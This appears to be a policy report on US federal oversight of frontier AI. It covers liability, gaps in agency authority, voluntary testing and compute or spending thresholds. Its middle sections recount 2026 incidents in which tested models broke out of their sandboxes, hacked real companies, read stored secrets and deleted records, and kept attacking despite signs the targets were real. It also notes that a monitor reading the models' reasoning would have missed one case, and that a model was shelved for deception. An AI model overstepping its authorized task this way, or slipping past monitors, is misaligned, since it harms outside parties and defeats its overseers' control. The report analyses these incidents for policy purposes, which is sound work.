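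Agents are the hardest of the five cases for the argument, because "the use" can be anything the user asks for. Existing law will usually make someone bear the loss, often the user, who had the least ability to prevent it. A rule on liability and record-keeping for all agents would apply across sectors, but it would still regulate what the agent does rather than how the developer trained it.

The argument is therefore stronger against a general licensing system for models than against more limited duties on developers. To regulate a use well, an agency and a deployer need to know what the model was tested for, when it changed and what it did in a given case, and often only the developer has that information. Requiring developers to disclose it would strengthen the sector agencies without replacing them. Regulating uses offers much less protection when a model does damage inside the developer's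 own company, before any customer has used it.

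## Risks from the most capable models that no federal agency is charged with preventing

The frontier-model bills in Congress mostly concern four risks: that a model helps someone build a biological or chemical weapon, that it carries out or assists a cyberattack, that its developer loses control of it, and that it does damage inside the company before release. The public evidence is uneven. It includes break-ins at real companies for cyberattacks. The best experiment on biological weapons found little effect, but it used models now well over a year old.

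### Biological and chemical weapons

Language models do well on written biology tests, sometimes better than experts. But they may be of little use to an untrained person in a laboratory, where much depends on manual skill and noticing when something has gone wrong. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little laboratory experience.

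The participants worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet without language models. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions. Five tasks together represented the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and the assessors did not know who had used a model.

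Four of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). So few people finished that the trial could have missed a sizable effect in either direction. The group with models did somewhat better on partial measures. For example, 69 percent of them grew cells successfully, compared with 55 percent of the others, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that a model made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6. The models often supplied wrong genetic sequences, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

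These results are reassuring about novices using mid-2025 models, but they do not show what a trained biologist could do with a model, and the trial did not cover chemical weapons. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so Hong and colleagues want further laboratory trials as capabilities improve.

Federal law makes it a crime to develop a biological weapon, and the Departments of Health and Human Services and Agriculture control who may possess the most dangerous pathogens. Neither department has authority over a model that gives laboratory advice. If next year's version of the trial found a tenfold effect, no federal official would have a duty to respond.

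### The break-ins of 2026

In explaining the President's June order on AI security, the House Republican Policy Committee (2026) acknowledged that the most capable models can find unknown software flaws, write working attacks on them and carry out complex operations with little human help. Seven weeks after the order, OpenAI disclosed a case in which its models had done much of this without anyone intending it.

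On July 21, 2026, OpenAI said that its models had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, and another was a more capable, unreleased model. They were supposed to solve an exercise in an isolated environment, but they got out and looked for the solution on other companies' systems.

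The models ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported from the company's technical account. They also entered OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for a security monitoring tool. Within ten days, OpenAI found that the incident had affected more outside organizations than it first reported, according to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026).

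The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search more than 141,000 of its own test runs. On July 30 it announced that three of its models had entered the systems of three organizations, as Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported. An outside partner had built the tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

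Anthropic (2026) later published a detailed assessment. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, and then got into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 misidentified a real company as the fictional target of the same name, downloaded its users' data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into other parties' accounts but stopped when it identified them as real. The assessment added a fourth incident, from January 2026, which the first search had missed.

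More cases followed. On August 4 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. Meta disclosed that its models had also entered real systems during testing. Google confirmed similar incidents in September, according to The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

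None of these incidents caused harm near the scale that the bills call catastrophic, but they show that current models can break into real organizations without a human attacker directing each step. Several developers running different tests also made the same kind of mistake in containing the models.

### Loss of control

Loss of control means that a model acts outside the limits its operators set and they fail to stop it in time. The 2026 incidents are evidence for a limited version of this risk.

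Anthropic first described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written in their reasoning that the systems were simulated. In September it withdrew that account. It now believes the models tended to dismiss strong evidence that the systems were real and were willing to do harm to finish the exercise. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 test with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model acknowledged a greater chance of harm but attacked anyway. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

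Newer models do better, but how much better is uncertain. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two later models did so about 30 percent of the time. The later models attacked only after stating that the environment was simulated, so their behavior on a real network could differ.

Anthropic found no sign that its models had tried to hide what they did, work with other models or pursue any goal beyond the assigned exercise. The evidence therefore supports concern about models that take a task further than their operators intended, but it does not show models with plans of their own, the risk that worries some researchers most.

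Anthropic also checked whether its newest automated monitors would have caught the incidents. A monitor that blocks dangerous actions as they happen reliably detected the behavior. One that reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning led it to treat the target as simulated. An outside inspector relying on the same records could make the same mistake.

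### Models inside the company

At least two of the models in these incidents had not been released. Anthropic never intended its research model for general release, although it was about as capable as Mythos 5. Developers use such models to write code and run experiments, and they test them without some of the safeguards that customers' versions have. In each run in Anthropic's four incidents, the model actively worked for between 10 and 34 hours.

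A company can take months to notice an incident. Anthropic discovered its January incident in August, after an outside company's disclosure prompted it to look. It then searched about 481 million records of model activity. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million of them for closer review, and the search found no other cases as serious. Axios reported that OpenAI had seen warning signs weeks before the Hugging Face break-in.

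Sector-specific rules seldom cover a developer's internal tests, which involve no customer or regulated transaction. The people at risk have no relationship with the developer and may not know that a model caused the damage.

### Which federal official could have stepped in?

On the day after OpenAI's disclosure, several federal agencies had part of the authority needed to read the test logs, examine the unreleased model and suspend further tests until the company had fixed the problem.

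The Justice Department enforces the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorization. Prosecutors can obtain logs with a grand jury subpoena or a search warrant. But they must prove that a person had criminal intent, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic meant its tests to reach outside systems. Even the part of the act that punishes reckless damage requires the access to be intentional. *Oversight by Invitation* (Loring, Lee and colleagues, 2026) considers a federal case over an AI agent's truly inadvertent intrusion unlikely, and notes that the Supreme Court has narrowed the act. A developer that kept running the same test after one break-in would have more trouble calling the next one an accident. The act also lets victims sue for their losses, but it gives no official the power to suspend a model.

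The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps organizations defend against and recover from attacks. Its binding directives apply only to civilian federal agencies. Congress has given it a narrow subpoena power to identify the owners of vulnerable devices in critical infrastructure. CISA could have helped Hugging Face, but it could not have demanded anything from OpenAI.

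The FTC came closest to getting the logs. It began a consumer protection probe in the summer, and its investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic became public at the end of September (Walker, 2026, *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*). On October 14, twelve weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, it sent each company a civil subpoena more than 50 pages long. The subpoenas asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, according to Curi (2026) in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. An agency spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026).

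On October 26 the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. People at other AI companies had received similar demands (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

The FTC's interest in marketing materials suggests a deception case, arguing that the companies promised more safety than they delivered. An unfairness case would be harder because most of the known victims were businesses, although the user data that Opus 4.7 downloaded may have belonged to consumers. The FTC's data security settlements have often required 20 years of outside assessments, so the probe could end in lasting duties, but only for the companies that settled. The commission would also have to go to court to stop a test already under way.

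Securities law applies to companies that sell shares to the public. Anthropic filed to do so on October 26 and warned investors in its filing that the FTC's investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can punish a company for misleading investors about such risks. A rule it adopted in 2023 gives listed companies four business days to disclose a cyber incident once they judge it important to investors. The rule concerns attacks that endanger a company's own systems and data, so it may not cover a model that damages a stranger's network. The developer also need not tell the SEC about harm too small to matter to shareholders.

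President Biden's revoked 2023 order, which relied on the Defense Production Act, was the most direct federal demand for information so far. A president could invoke the act again, although most of its powers expire unless Congress renews them. The 2023 order covered training runs and test results, so a new one would have to specifically require reports of incidents. The act's information powers do not allow the government to stop a company from running its own model.

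In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a June 12 letter requiring Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to the models. Anthropic responded by cutting off all users. Commerce withdrew the requirement on June 30, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

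The legal basis for the letter is doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says it is unsettled whether a company exports anything when a foreigner prompts a model and gets a reply. Export controls would also have been a poor fit for the July incidents because they restrict who may have access to a technology, so a developer could comply by assigning the same dangerous test to American employees.

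| Authority | Obtain the logs | Examine the model | Order a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department, computer-crime law | Yes, in a criminal investigation | Possibly, with a warrant | No |
| CISA | No | No | No |
| FTC | Yes, in a consumer protection investigation | Possibly, as part of the investigation | Only through a court |
| SEC | Yes, in a securities investigation | Unlikely | No |
| Defense Production Act | Test results, if a president invokes it again | No | No |
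| Commerce, export controls | Possibly, as a license condition | Possibly, as a license condition | Only for access by foreign persons |

An official could therefore have obtained the logs eventually by investigating fraud, hacking or false advertising. But none of the powers in the table would have allowed an agency to act in July solely because a model had escaped from a test.

### What the government does by agreement

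Without a statute, the federal government relies on developers to cooperate. CAISI, the Commerce Department unit that some bills would turn into a regulator, tests models under agreements with the companies. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements with CAISI's predecessor in 2024. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give CAISI early access to their most advanced models (Washington Examiner, *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*, 2026). CAISI examines the models for risks to cybersecurity and national security and for possible misuse, but it has no legal power to demand a model or delay a release.

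President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 added a larger voluntary program, which asks developers for up to 30 days of access to a model before its release. An earlier draft would have asked for up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14. Trump had planned to sign that draft on May 21 but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to BGR Group (2026).

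Much of the order concerns the government's own defenses. Its text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 30 days to prioritize protecting military, intelligence and civilian systems. It gave the Treasury the same deadline to set up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies could coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. The order also called for more hiring through the government's Tech Force, which had hired only 10 people by late May, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

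The program for frontier models was due within 60 days, by August 1. Agencies were to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models." Developers could choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners." The White House framework that followed became public in August and is also voluntary.

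The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory license or permit for developing or releasing a model. This is narrower than the ban on agency licensing that Defense One reported, because it leaves other statutes unchanged. Ten days later, Commerce relied on one of those statutes to require a license for Mythos and Fable. The order therefore gives developers little protection from licensing. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, describes Commerce's step as a de facto licensing regime that the government improvised without due process for the company.

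On September 29 the administration went further with the same approach, announcing another order and an accord with AI companies. The Vice President emphasized the administration's preference for working with companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). Trump has called the accord "morally binding."

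In early October a new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told companies to notify the government immediately of incidents and correct them, after an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications to the government. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the task force, and its other leaders include FTC chair Andrew Ferguson. At its first formal meeting, on October 15, it commissioned a report on AI risks and began a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle the technology. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, it did not discuss new laws or rules. No statute sets a penalty for a company that ignores the notification demand, though news reports have called it a mandate.

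### What a voluntary scheme cannot secure

Voluntary access lets agencies begin testing within weeks, and developers may speak more openly to testers than to a regulator that could fine them. But the government sees only what a developer agrees to show it, and a developer in a hurry can decline to take part. Loring and colleagues point out that the companies most likely to volunteer already test their models, so the scheme adds the least to their testing.

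The June program would have missed much of what went wrong in the summer. Its access period comes before a model's release to "trusted partners", a term the order does not define. A model kept for internal use, as Anthropic's research model was, never reaches that point. The program also assesses only hacking abilities, so a model could be useful for making biological weapons without becoming a covered frontier model.

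The program gives government testers no power to delay a release, even when they find something alarming. They can try to persuade the company, or the administration can use an unrelated power, such as export controls, FTC investigations or government contracts. In February 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company declined to relax its restrictions on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. A developer might well agree to voluntary testing because it fears such measures. But this pressure depends on a company's relations with the administration, and a company cannot find out in advance what it must do to comply.

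The companies' accounts of the incidents also show why outside verification matters. OpenAI's first report understated the number of organizations affected. Anthropic's first report missed an incident and gave an explanation the company later abandoned. Both companies corrected their reports, and haste is enough to explain the errors. But the public learned of the corrections only because the companies chose to publish them.

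Anthropic has since hired METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate independently. Their eight-week agreement, which they can extend by mutual consent, gives METR broad access to records and staff. This is more scrutiny than any federal agency had arranged by early September, but another developer could decline to hire an outside investigator.

### Restraint and resilience

Developers have also held back models without a legal order. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said that the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model had shown more deception and more trouble staying within authorized tasks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal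 safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Giving up a planned release can hurt a company in a competitive market, so this is better evidence of restraint than a published promise. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

Anthropic looked for incidents that outsiders might never have traced to it and published findings that embarrassed it. A law with heavy penalties could discourage such searches, so a federal framework would need to avoid punishing companies for finding their own mistakes.

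Self-restraint is unreliable because the company sets the standard and can change it. OpenAI made its decision while facing public anger over the summer's incidents, and a developer under less scrutiny might have decided differently. Canceling a release also does not prevent the company from using the model internally. GPT-6.1 Astra's reported trouble staying within authorized tasks would matter there too, and the Hugging Face incident involved a model that the public could not yet use.

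Another objection is that policymakers pay too much attention to models and too little to society's ability to withstand them. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that societal resilience is the most neglected defense against AI risks. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but think the pace of AI's effects will depend on how fast people and organizations change. On this view, hospitals and banks that fix software flaws quickly are safer from every attacker, including those using models beyond the reach of American law.

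This is a strong argument for the defensive half of the June order, which a future Congress could fund and make permanent. It applies less well to biology, where a new vaccine takes far longer to produce and distribute than a software fix. It is also compatible with legislation, since Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan themselves call for institutional reform. Defenders also need to know what they are preparing for, but the June order lets developers decide whether to report the flaws their new models find. If a developer doesn't report a flaw, the Treasury's clearinghouse can't warn a rural hospital about it.

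## Deciding which models and companies to cover

A federal law that requires developers to report software flaws, or to do anything else about a dangerous model, has to define which developers it covers. If it covers too few, the next dangerous model may come from a company with no duties under the law. Covering too many would mean that a ten-person startup needs compliance lawyers and the regulator spends its time reading paperwork about harmless models.

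Drafters can define coverage by a model's training compute, measured capability or use, or by its developer's revenue or development spending. Proposals often give this choice too little attention. Khan observed that OpenAI's blueprint specified preemption in far more detail than its threshold definitions, though much of the rest depends on those definitions.

### Five possible tests

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and so know whether the law will apply. More compute has generally produced more capable models, which makes it a rough guide to risk. But that relationship shifts as training methods improve, and training compute excludes the computing a model does when it works through a user's problem.

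Outsiders also have trouble checking the figure. CSIS reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed only three models above 10^26 operations: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. CSIS infers that California's law would in practice cover only xAI and OpenAI, which seems unlikely because Anthropic and Google also sell leading models. The list probably reflects what outsiders can estimate, so a regulator would need the power to demand the figure from developers.

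A revenue threshold is easy to audit, and companies with high revenue can afford to comply. But revenue is a poor guide to danger, because a laboratory funded by investors can train a frontier model before it sells anything. A threshold based on development spending would cover that laboratory, but private companies seldom publish such figures, and accountants can disagree about what to include. A spending threshold would also miss developers who find a cheaper way to reach the same capability.

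Measured capability comes closest to what the law is trying to control. President Trump's June order uses it to single out models that are good at hacking. But someone must test a model before anyone knows whether the law applies to it, and a developer outside the law has no duty to allow the test. Capabilities are also hard to define. Reason complained that the Sanders–Casar ban on superintelligent AI would criminalize today's AI as well.

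Rules that cover AI systems based on their use follow the harm most closely in lending or medicine, but they don't cover a model that breaks into other companies' systems while its developer is testing it. Some bills therefore combine approaches. The *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section* from Sen. Blackburn's office describes a Senate bill that defines both a "frontier AI model" and a "high-risk AI system" and places a duty of care on AI developers.

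The leading texts start from compute and differ mostly in what they add to it.

| Text | What brings a developer or model in | How the line can move |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | More than 10^26 operations; revenue and spending tests for heavier duties | Commerce can raise it |
| Great American AI Act draft | More than 10^26 operations and $50 million in annual revenue; $500 million for heavier duties | Yearly recommendations from 2028 |
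| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Training compute | Energy Department proposes, Congress approves |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; $500 million in annual revenue for heavier duties | Official recommendations |
| EU AI Act | 10^23 operations for basic duties, 10^25 for the heaviest | AI Office can also designate smaller models |

### Counting the operations

For the main training run of a language model, engineers use a simple approximation:

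operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are essentially the model's weights, and tokens are the words or word fragments it learns from. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes roughly four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the formula counts only these "active" parameters.

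Training a model with 500 billion active parameters on 40 trillion tokens takes 6 × (500 × 10^9) × (40 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which is above the 10^26 threshold. Training a model with 35 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3 × 10^24 operations, roughly a thirtieth of the threshold.

The FRONTIER Act counts the operations used in the main training run and in fine-tuning (further training on specialized data), reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and other substantial modifications. A developer that uses 8 × 10^25 operations in the main run and 3 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning therefore exceeds the threshold.

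The wording is less clear when two companies contribute to a model. Suppose a startup downloads a model that took 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train and spends $20,000 adapting it to legal documents. The bill counts "the original training run" along with modifications that the developer makes to "a preceding foundation model". This could be read as counting the original run toward the startup's total, which would make it a frontier developer, or as counting only the startup's own computing. California's definition, in the text published by Counsel Stack, has the same ambiguity.

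The EU gives companies that fine-tune a model only light transparency duties, according to CSIS. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered fine-tuned models only if the computing for fine-tuning cost at least $10 million. A similar provision in the federal bill would spare the startup.

### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers with cumulative duties. All frontier developers must publish reports on their models and report critical safety incidents. Large developers also need a safety framework and a yearly audit, and very large ones also need a licensed evaluator.

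| Tier | Training compute | Gross revenue, past 36 months | AI development spending, past 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | More than 10^26 operations | No test | No test |
| Large frontier developer | More than 10^26 operations | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion |
| Very large frontier developer | More than 10^26 operations | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion |

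A developer must meet both financial tests to enter a higher tier. The calculation includes its affiliates and is redone on the first day of each month, so a fast-growing company's duties can increase before the calendar year ends. These figures come from the July text and could change in the updated version, which Trahan announced in November, according to Targeted News Service.

The bill defines spending as money for developing, training, modifying, securing or evaluating AI, however the company accounts for it. It does not explain how to divide the cost of a data center that trains models at night and serves customers by day. That division could determine whether a company spending around $10 billion needs a licensed evaluator.

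The definition of an affiliate has a more serious flaw. It covers companies that control one another "through an intermediary", whereas most such definitions cover control "directly or indirectly". Under a literal reading, a laboratory owned directly by a rich parent company might not have to count the parent's revenue. A court might well treat direct control as covered anyway, but Congress could correct the definition in a few words.

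The June discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), used revenue alone to separate its tiers. A company needed more than $50 million in revenue in the previous calendar year to count as a frontier developer, and more than $500 million to count as a large one. The state laws compared with the draft in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) apply a revenue test only to large developers, so the June draft would have exempted some developers that the states cover.

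The switch to spending changes which companies count as large developers. A company that earns $100 million a year and spends $2 billion a year on AI was a small developer under the June draft but is a large one under the FRONTIER Act. A company that earns $600 million a year and spends $300 million a year on AI goes from large to small, because its spending over 36 months is only $900 million. The new test suits the purpose better because the first company is more likely to build the more capable model.

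### Four hypothetical developers

The following companies are invented, but each resembles a kind of developer that a national framework will have to deal with.

| Developer | Largest training run | Revenue, 36 months | AI spending, 36 months | Status under the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giant | 6 × 10^26 | $60 billion | $50 billion | Very large |
| Rich laboratory without products | 2 × 10^26 | None | $12 billion | Base tier |
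| Maker of small distilled models | 3 × 10^24 | $200 million | $150 million | Outside the act |
| Foreign publisher of open weights | 3 × 10^26 | $900 million | $2 billion | Large, on paper |

The law would clearly cover the giant, but not everything it makes. The safety framework and public reports are required only for "frontier models", those above the compute threshold. If the giant trains a small, cheap version of its best model with 3 × 10^24 operations, neither duty applies to that version, even though the company is in the top tier.

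A laboratory that spends enough for the top tier but has too little revenue for either higher tier stays in the bottom tier, even if it spends $100 billion. It must report incidents and publish a report when it releases a model, but it needs no safety framework, audit or licensed evaluator. Internal use most needs watching at companies that keep their models to themselves while developing more powerful ones. Dropping the revenue test would make the bill match the summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, which describes the higher tiers as "keyed to AI-related development expenditures".

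The bill also does not define gross revenue. A laboratory with $5 billion in the bank at 4 percent earns $200 million a year in interest, and if that counts as revenue, the laboratory becomes a large developer after all. Congress should specify whether interest counts.

The third company uses distillation, training a small model on the answers of a larger one. The small model can gain much of the larger one's ability in some areas with a fraction of the computing. The bill counts the computing used to train the small model but not the larger one. Every tier requires a model above the compute threshold, so the company is not covered however much it earns or spends. The bill addresses distilled models only in its provisions on emergency orders, which can extend to models trained on a suspended model's outputs.

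New York's legislators tried to close this gap. An early version of their frontier law, the RAISE Act, covered distilled models that cost at least $5 million in compute, but the clause is not in the final text. CSIS attributes the clause to worries about DeepSeek-R1, a cheap and capable Chinese model from January 2025, and points out that naming one technique would miss small, powerful models made in other ways. A Michigan bill avoids that problem by basing coverage on spending. It covers a model that cost more than $5 million in compute if its developer spent more than $100 million on computing for its models over the previous 12 months.

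A foreign company can train a large model abroad and post its weights online, where anyone can download and run them. The definition of a frontier developer includes any entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", which seems to cover a company whose model Americans use. But courts presume that federal statutes apply only inside the United States, and in *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), the Supreme Court held that a general reference to foreign commerce does not overcome that presumption. Releasing a model to American users is probably connected closely enough to the United States for the law to apply, but a duty concerning training or internal use in another country is much more doubtful.

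Enforcement is harder still, because a publisher without American staff or assets can ignore a fine, and copies of its model keep working whatever happens to the publisher. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill treats an open-source release as deployment and would prohibit it unless the developer complies, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. That would restrict American publishers much more than foreign ones and could push users toward foreign models.

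Congress could instead place duties on the American companies that host foreign models or sell access to them. These companies are subject to US law, and many customers prefer a hosted model to running their own. The FRONTIER Act leaves them out unless they also train frontier models. SB 1047 went partway by requiring operators of computing clusters to check who their customers were. A hosting rule would let the government require tests of large foreign models before American businesses depend on them, though it would not stop someone from downloading the weights and running them privately.

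### Why a fixed compute line ages

A fixed computing threshold can become outdated in two ways. As computing gets cheaper, more companies cross it with models that no longer stand out. JD Supra cites a projection of around 30 models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Developers also learn to get the same capability from less computing, so newer models below the threshold match older ones above it.

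DeepSeek-R1 suggests how this can happen. The model reportedly cost only $6 million, but CSIS notes that the computing that led to it, including hundreds of experiments, seems to have cost much more. A developer that copies a finished method can skip most of those experiments.

A fixed compute threshold can become outdated quickly, even if the training compute needed for a given capability declines gradually. If that compute fell threefold a year, a dangerous ability that first appeared at 5 × 10^26 operations would be available below a threshold of 10^26 in about 18 months.

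Open-weight models add to the problem because they spread new abilities beyond the companies that first develop them. A law that affects only American developers of closed models delays that spread only until a publisher elsewhere releases an open model with similar abilities. The delay can be useful for fixing software flaws, but the shorter it is, the less chance Congress has to amend the law before the ability spreads.

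The version of the FRONTIER Act introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives lets a new Under Secretary of Commerce raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but not lower them. The official must consider improvements in algorithms, even though these are mainly a reason to lower the compute threshold. The official must also review the thresholds at least every two years, but only to decide whether "an increase is warranted". In the example above, the compute needed for the ability would have fallen below the threshold six months before the first review was due.

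It is reasonable to let an agency raise its thresholds but not lower them, because lowering them can bring thousands of companies under its authority without a vote in Congress. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill addresses this by letting the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition that takes effect only if Congress approves it by joint resolution. But a joint resolution must pass both chambers and go to the President, so this is little faster than passing a new law.

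The European approach is more practical. The EU's AI Office can designate an individual model below the 10^25 threshold as posing systemic risk, which triggers the heaviest duties for that model without changing the general threshold. An early version of California's SB 53 included a weaker measure, under which the attorney general would have reported dangerous small developers to the legislature. A federal version could require a written finding based on test results and let the developer challenge it in court. Startups would still know the general threshold, and the regulator could act on the rare small model that turned out to be dangerous.

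### The case for a bright line

Supporters of a fixed computing threshold reply that its simplicity is worth some errors. A developer can multiply three numbers to find out whether the law applies, without hiring an evaluator or waiting for an official's opinion. An agency with a small staff can check the result against computing records. Developers and the agency would have much more to dispute under a capability test.

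The line also excludes almost all small companies because training a model that reaches it is so expensive. If leading chips from 2023 rent for $2 an hour each and run at 40 percent of their peak speed, a training run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million. Few startups could cross the line by accident, except perhaps because the wording on modified models is unclear. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who cosponsored the FRONTIER Act, said the bill focuses on a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

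These are good reasons to use compute as the general rule, but weaker reasons to allow no exceptions. Newsom warned in his SB 1047 veto message that a law aimed at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized ones might prove just as dangerous. The FRONTIER Act is further limited to models "designed for generality of output", so it would not cover a model built solely to design proteins, whatever its size. A power to designate individual models would address Newsom's concern only if it extended to specialized models too.

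### The everyday uses that thresholds leave out

No compute threshold will cover most everyday uses of AI. A model with 35 billion parameters can score résumés, recommend that a bank refuse a loan, answer questions about a rash, serve as a chat companion for a lonely teenager or book a hotel room. A deployer can build any of these products with far fewer than 10^26 operations.

The bill also provides little oversight of products built on a frontier model. Its main duties concern catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. If an update to a frontier model causes 200 lenders to misread drivers' incomes, thousands of people may lose loans without anyone breaching these duties. A companion chatbot could also encourage one child to self-harm without anyone breaching them.

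The bill also fails to cover multi-step systems, because it measures each model separately. An agent built from three small models is exempt even if it can spend a customer's money and accept contracts. Adding up the models' training compute would not help, because the danger to the customer comes from the agent's permission to spend money.

Lowering the threshold to 10^24 would cover many of these models, but it would also give their developers duties about biological weapons and loss of control that have little to do with hotel bookings or loans. A rule for everyday uses needs its own test for whom it covers. For agents, it could apply to any company offering software that can spend money, sign contracts or submit official documents for a user, whatever the size of the underlying model.

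## Setting the safety standard developers must meet

Once Congress has decided which developers to cover, it has to decide how safe their models must be and who sets that standard. It can let each developer write its own rules, then hold the developer to them. It can impose a general duty to take reasonable care, which officials and courts then apply to particular cases. Or it can tell a federal agency to write technical standards that every covered developer must meet.

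The choice of standard could determine whether the configuration error that left Anthropic's tests connected to the internet counts as a violation. Under the company's own rules, the error is a violation only if the company had promised to check the connection. Under a duty of care, it is a violation if a careful developer would have checked. Under an agency standard, it is a violation only if officials had thought to require the check beforehand.

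### Rules the developer writes for itself

A safety framework is a developer's written protocol for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. It typically lists dangerous capabilities, describes the tests for them and sets thresholds at which the developer will add safeguards or withhold a model. Leading developers published such frameworks before any law required them to. California's SB 53 then required large developers to publish and follow one.

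OpenAI's blueprint would take this approach nationwide. Companies would evaluate their models for severe risks, including cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and progress toward AI that speeds up its own development. They would then apply "appropriate safeguards" and explain why any remaining risk is appropriately managed. CAISI would evaluate the most capable models before release and recommend changes, but the developer would still decide whether to release them.

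Developers know their own models best, and they can replace an outdated test without waiting for a new regulation. The White House's March 2026 framework also favored industry-led standards.

A developer can comply perfectly with a weak framework. If a framework requires extra safeguards only when a model can guide an untrained person through every step of making a virus, the developer could release a model that helps with nine steps out of ten without breaking its own rules. It could also rewrite the rules when a threshold becomes inconvenient. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, contends in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that this is already happening and that developers have retreated from safety commitments over the past year. Khan adds that OpenAI's blueprint never defines "severe risk", although its provisions on evaluations, whistleblowers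 and liability all depend on the term.

### A duty of care

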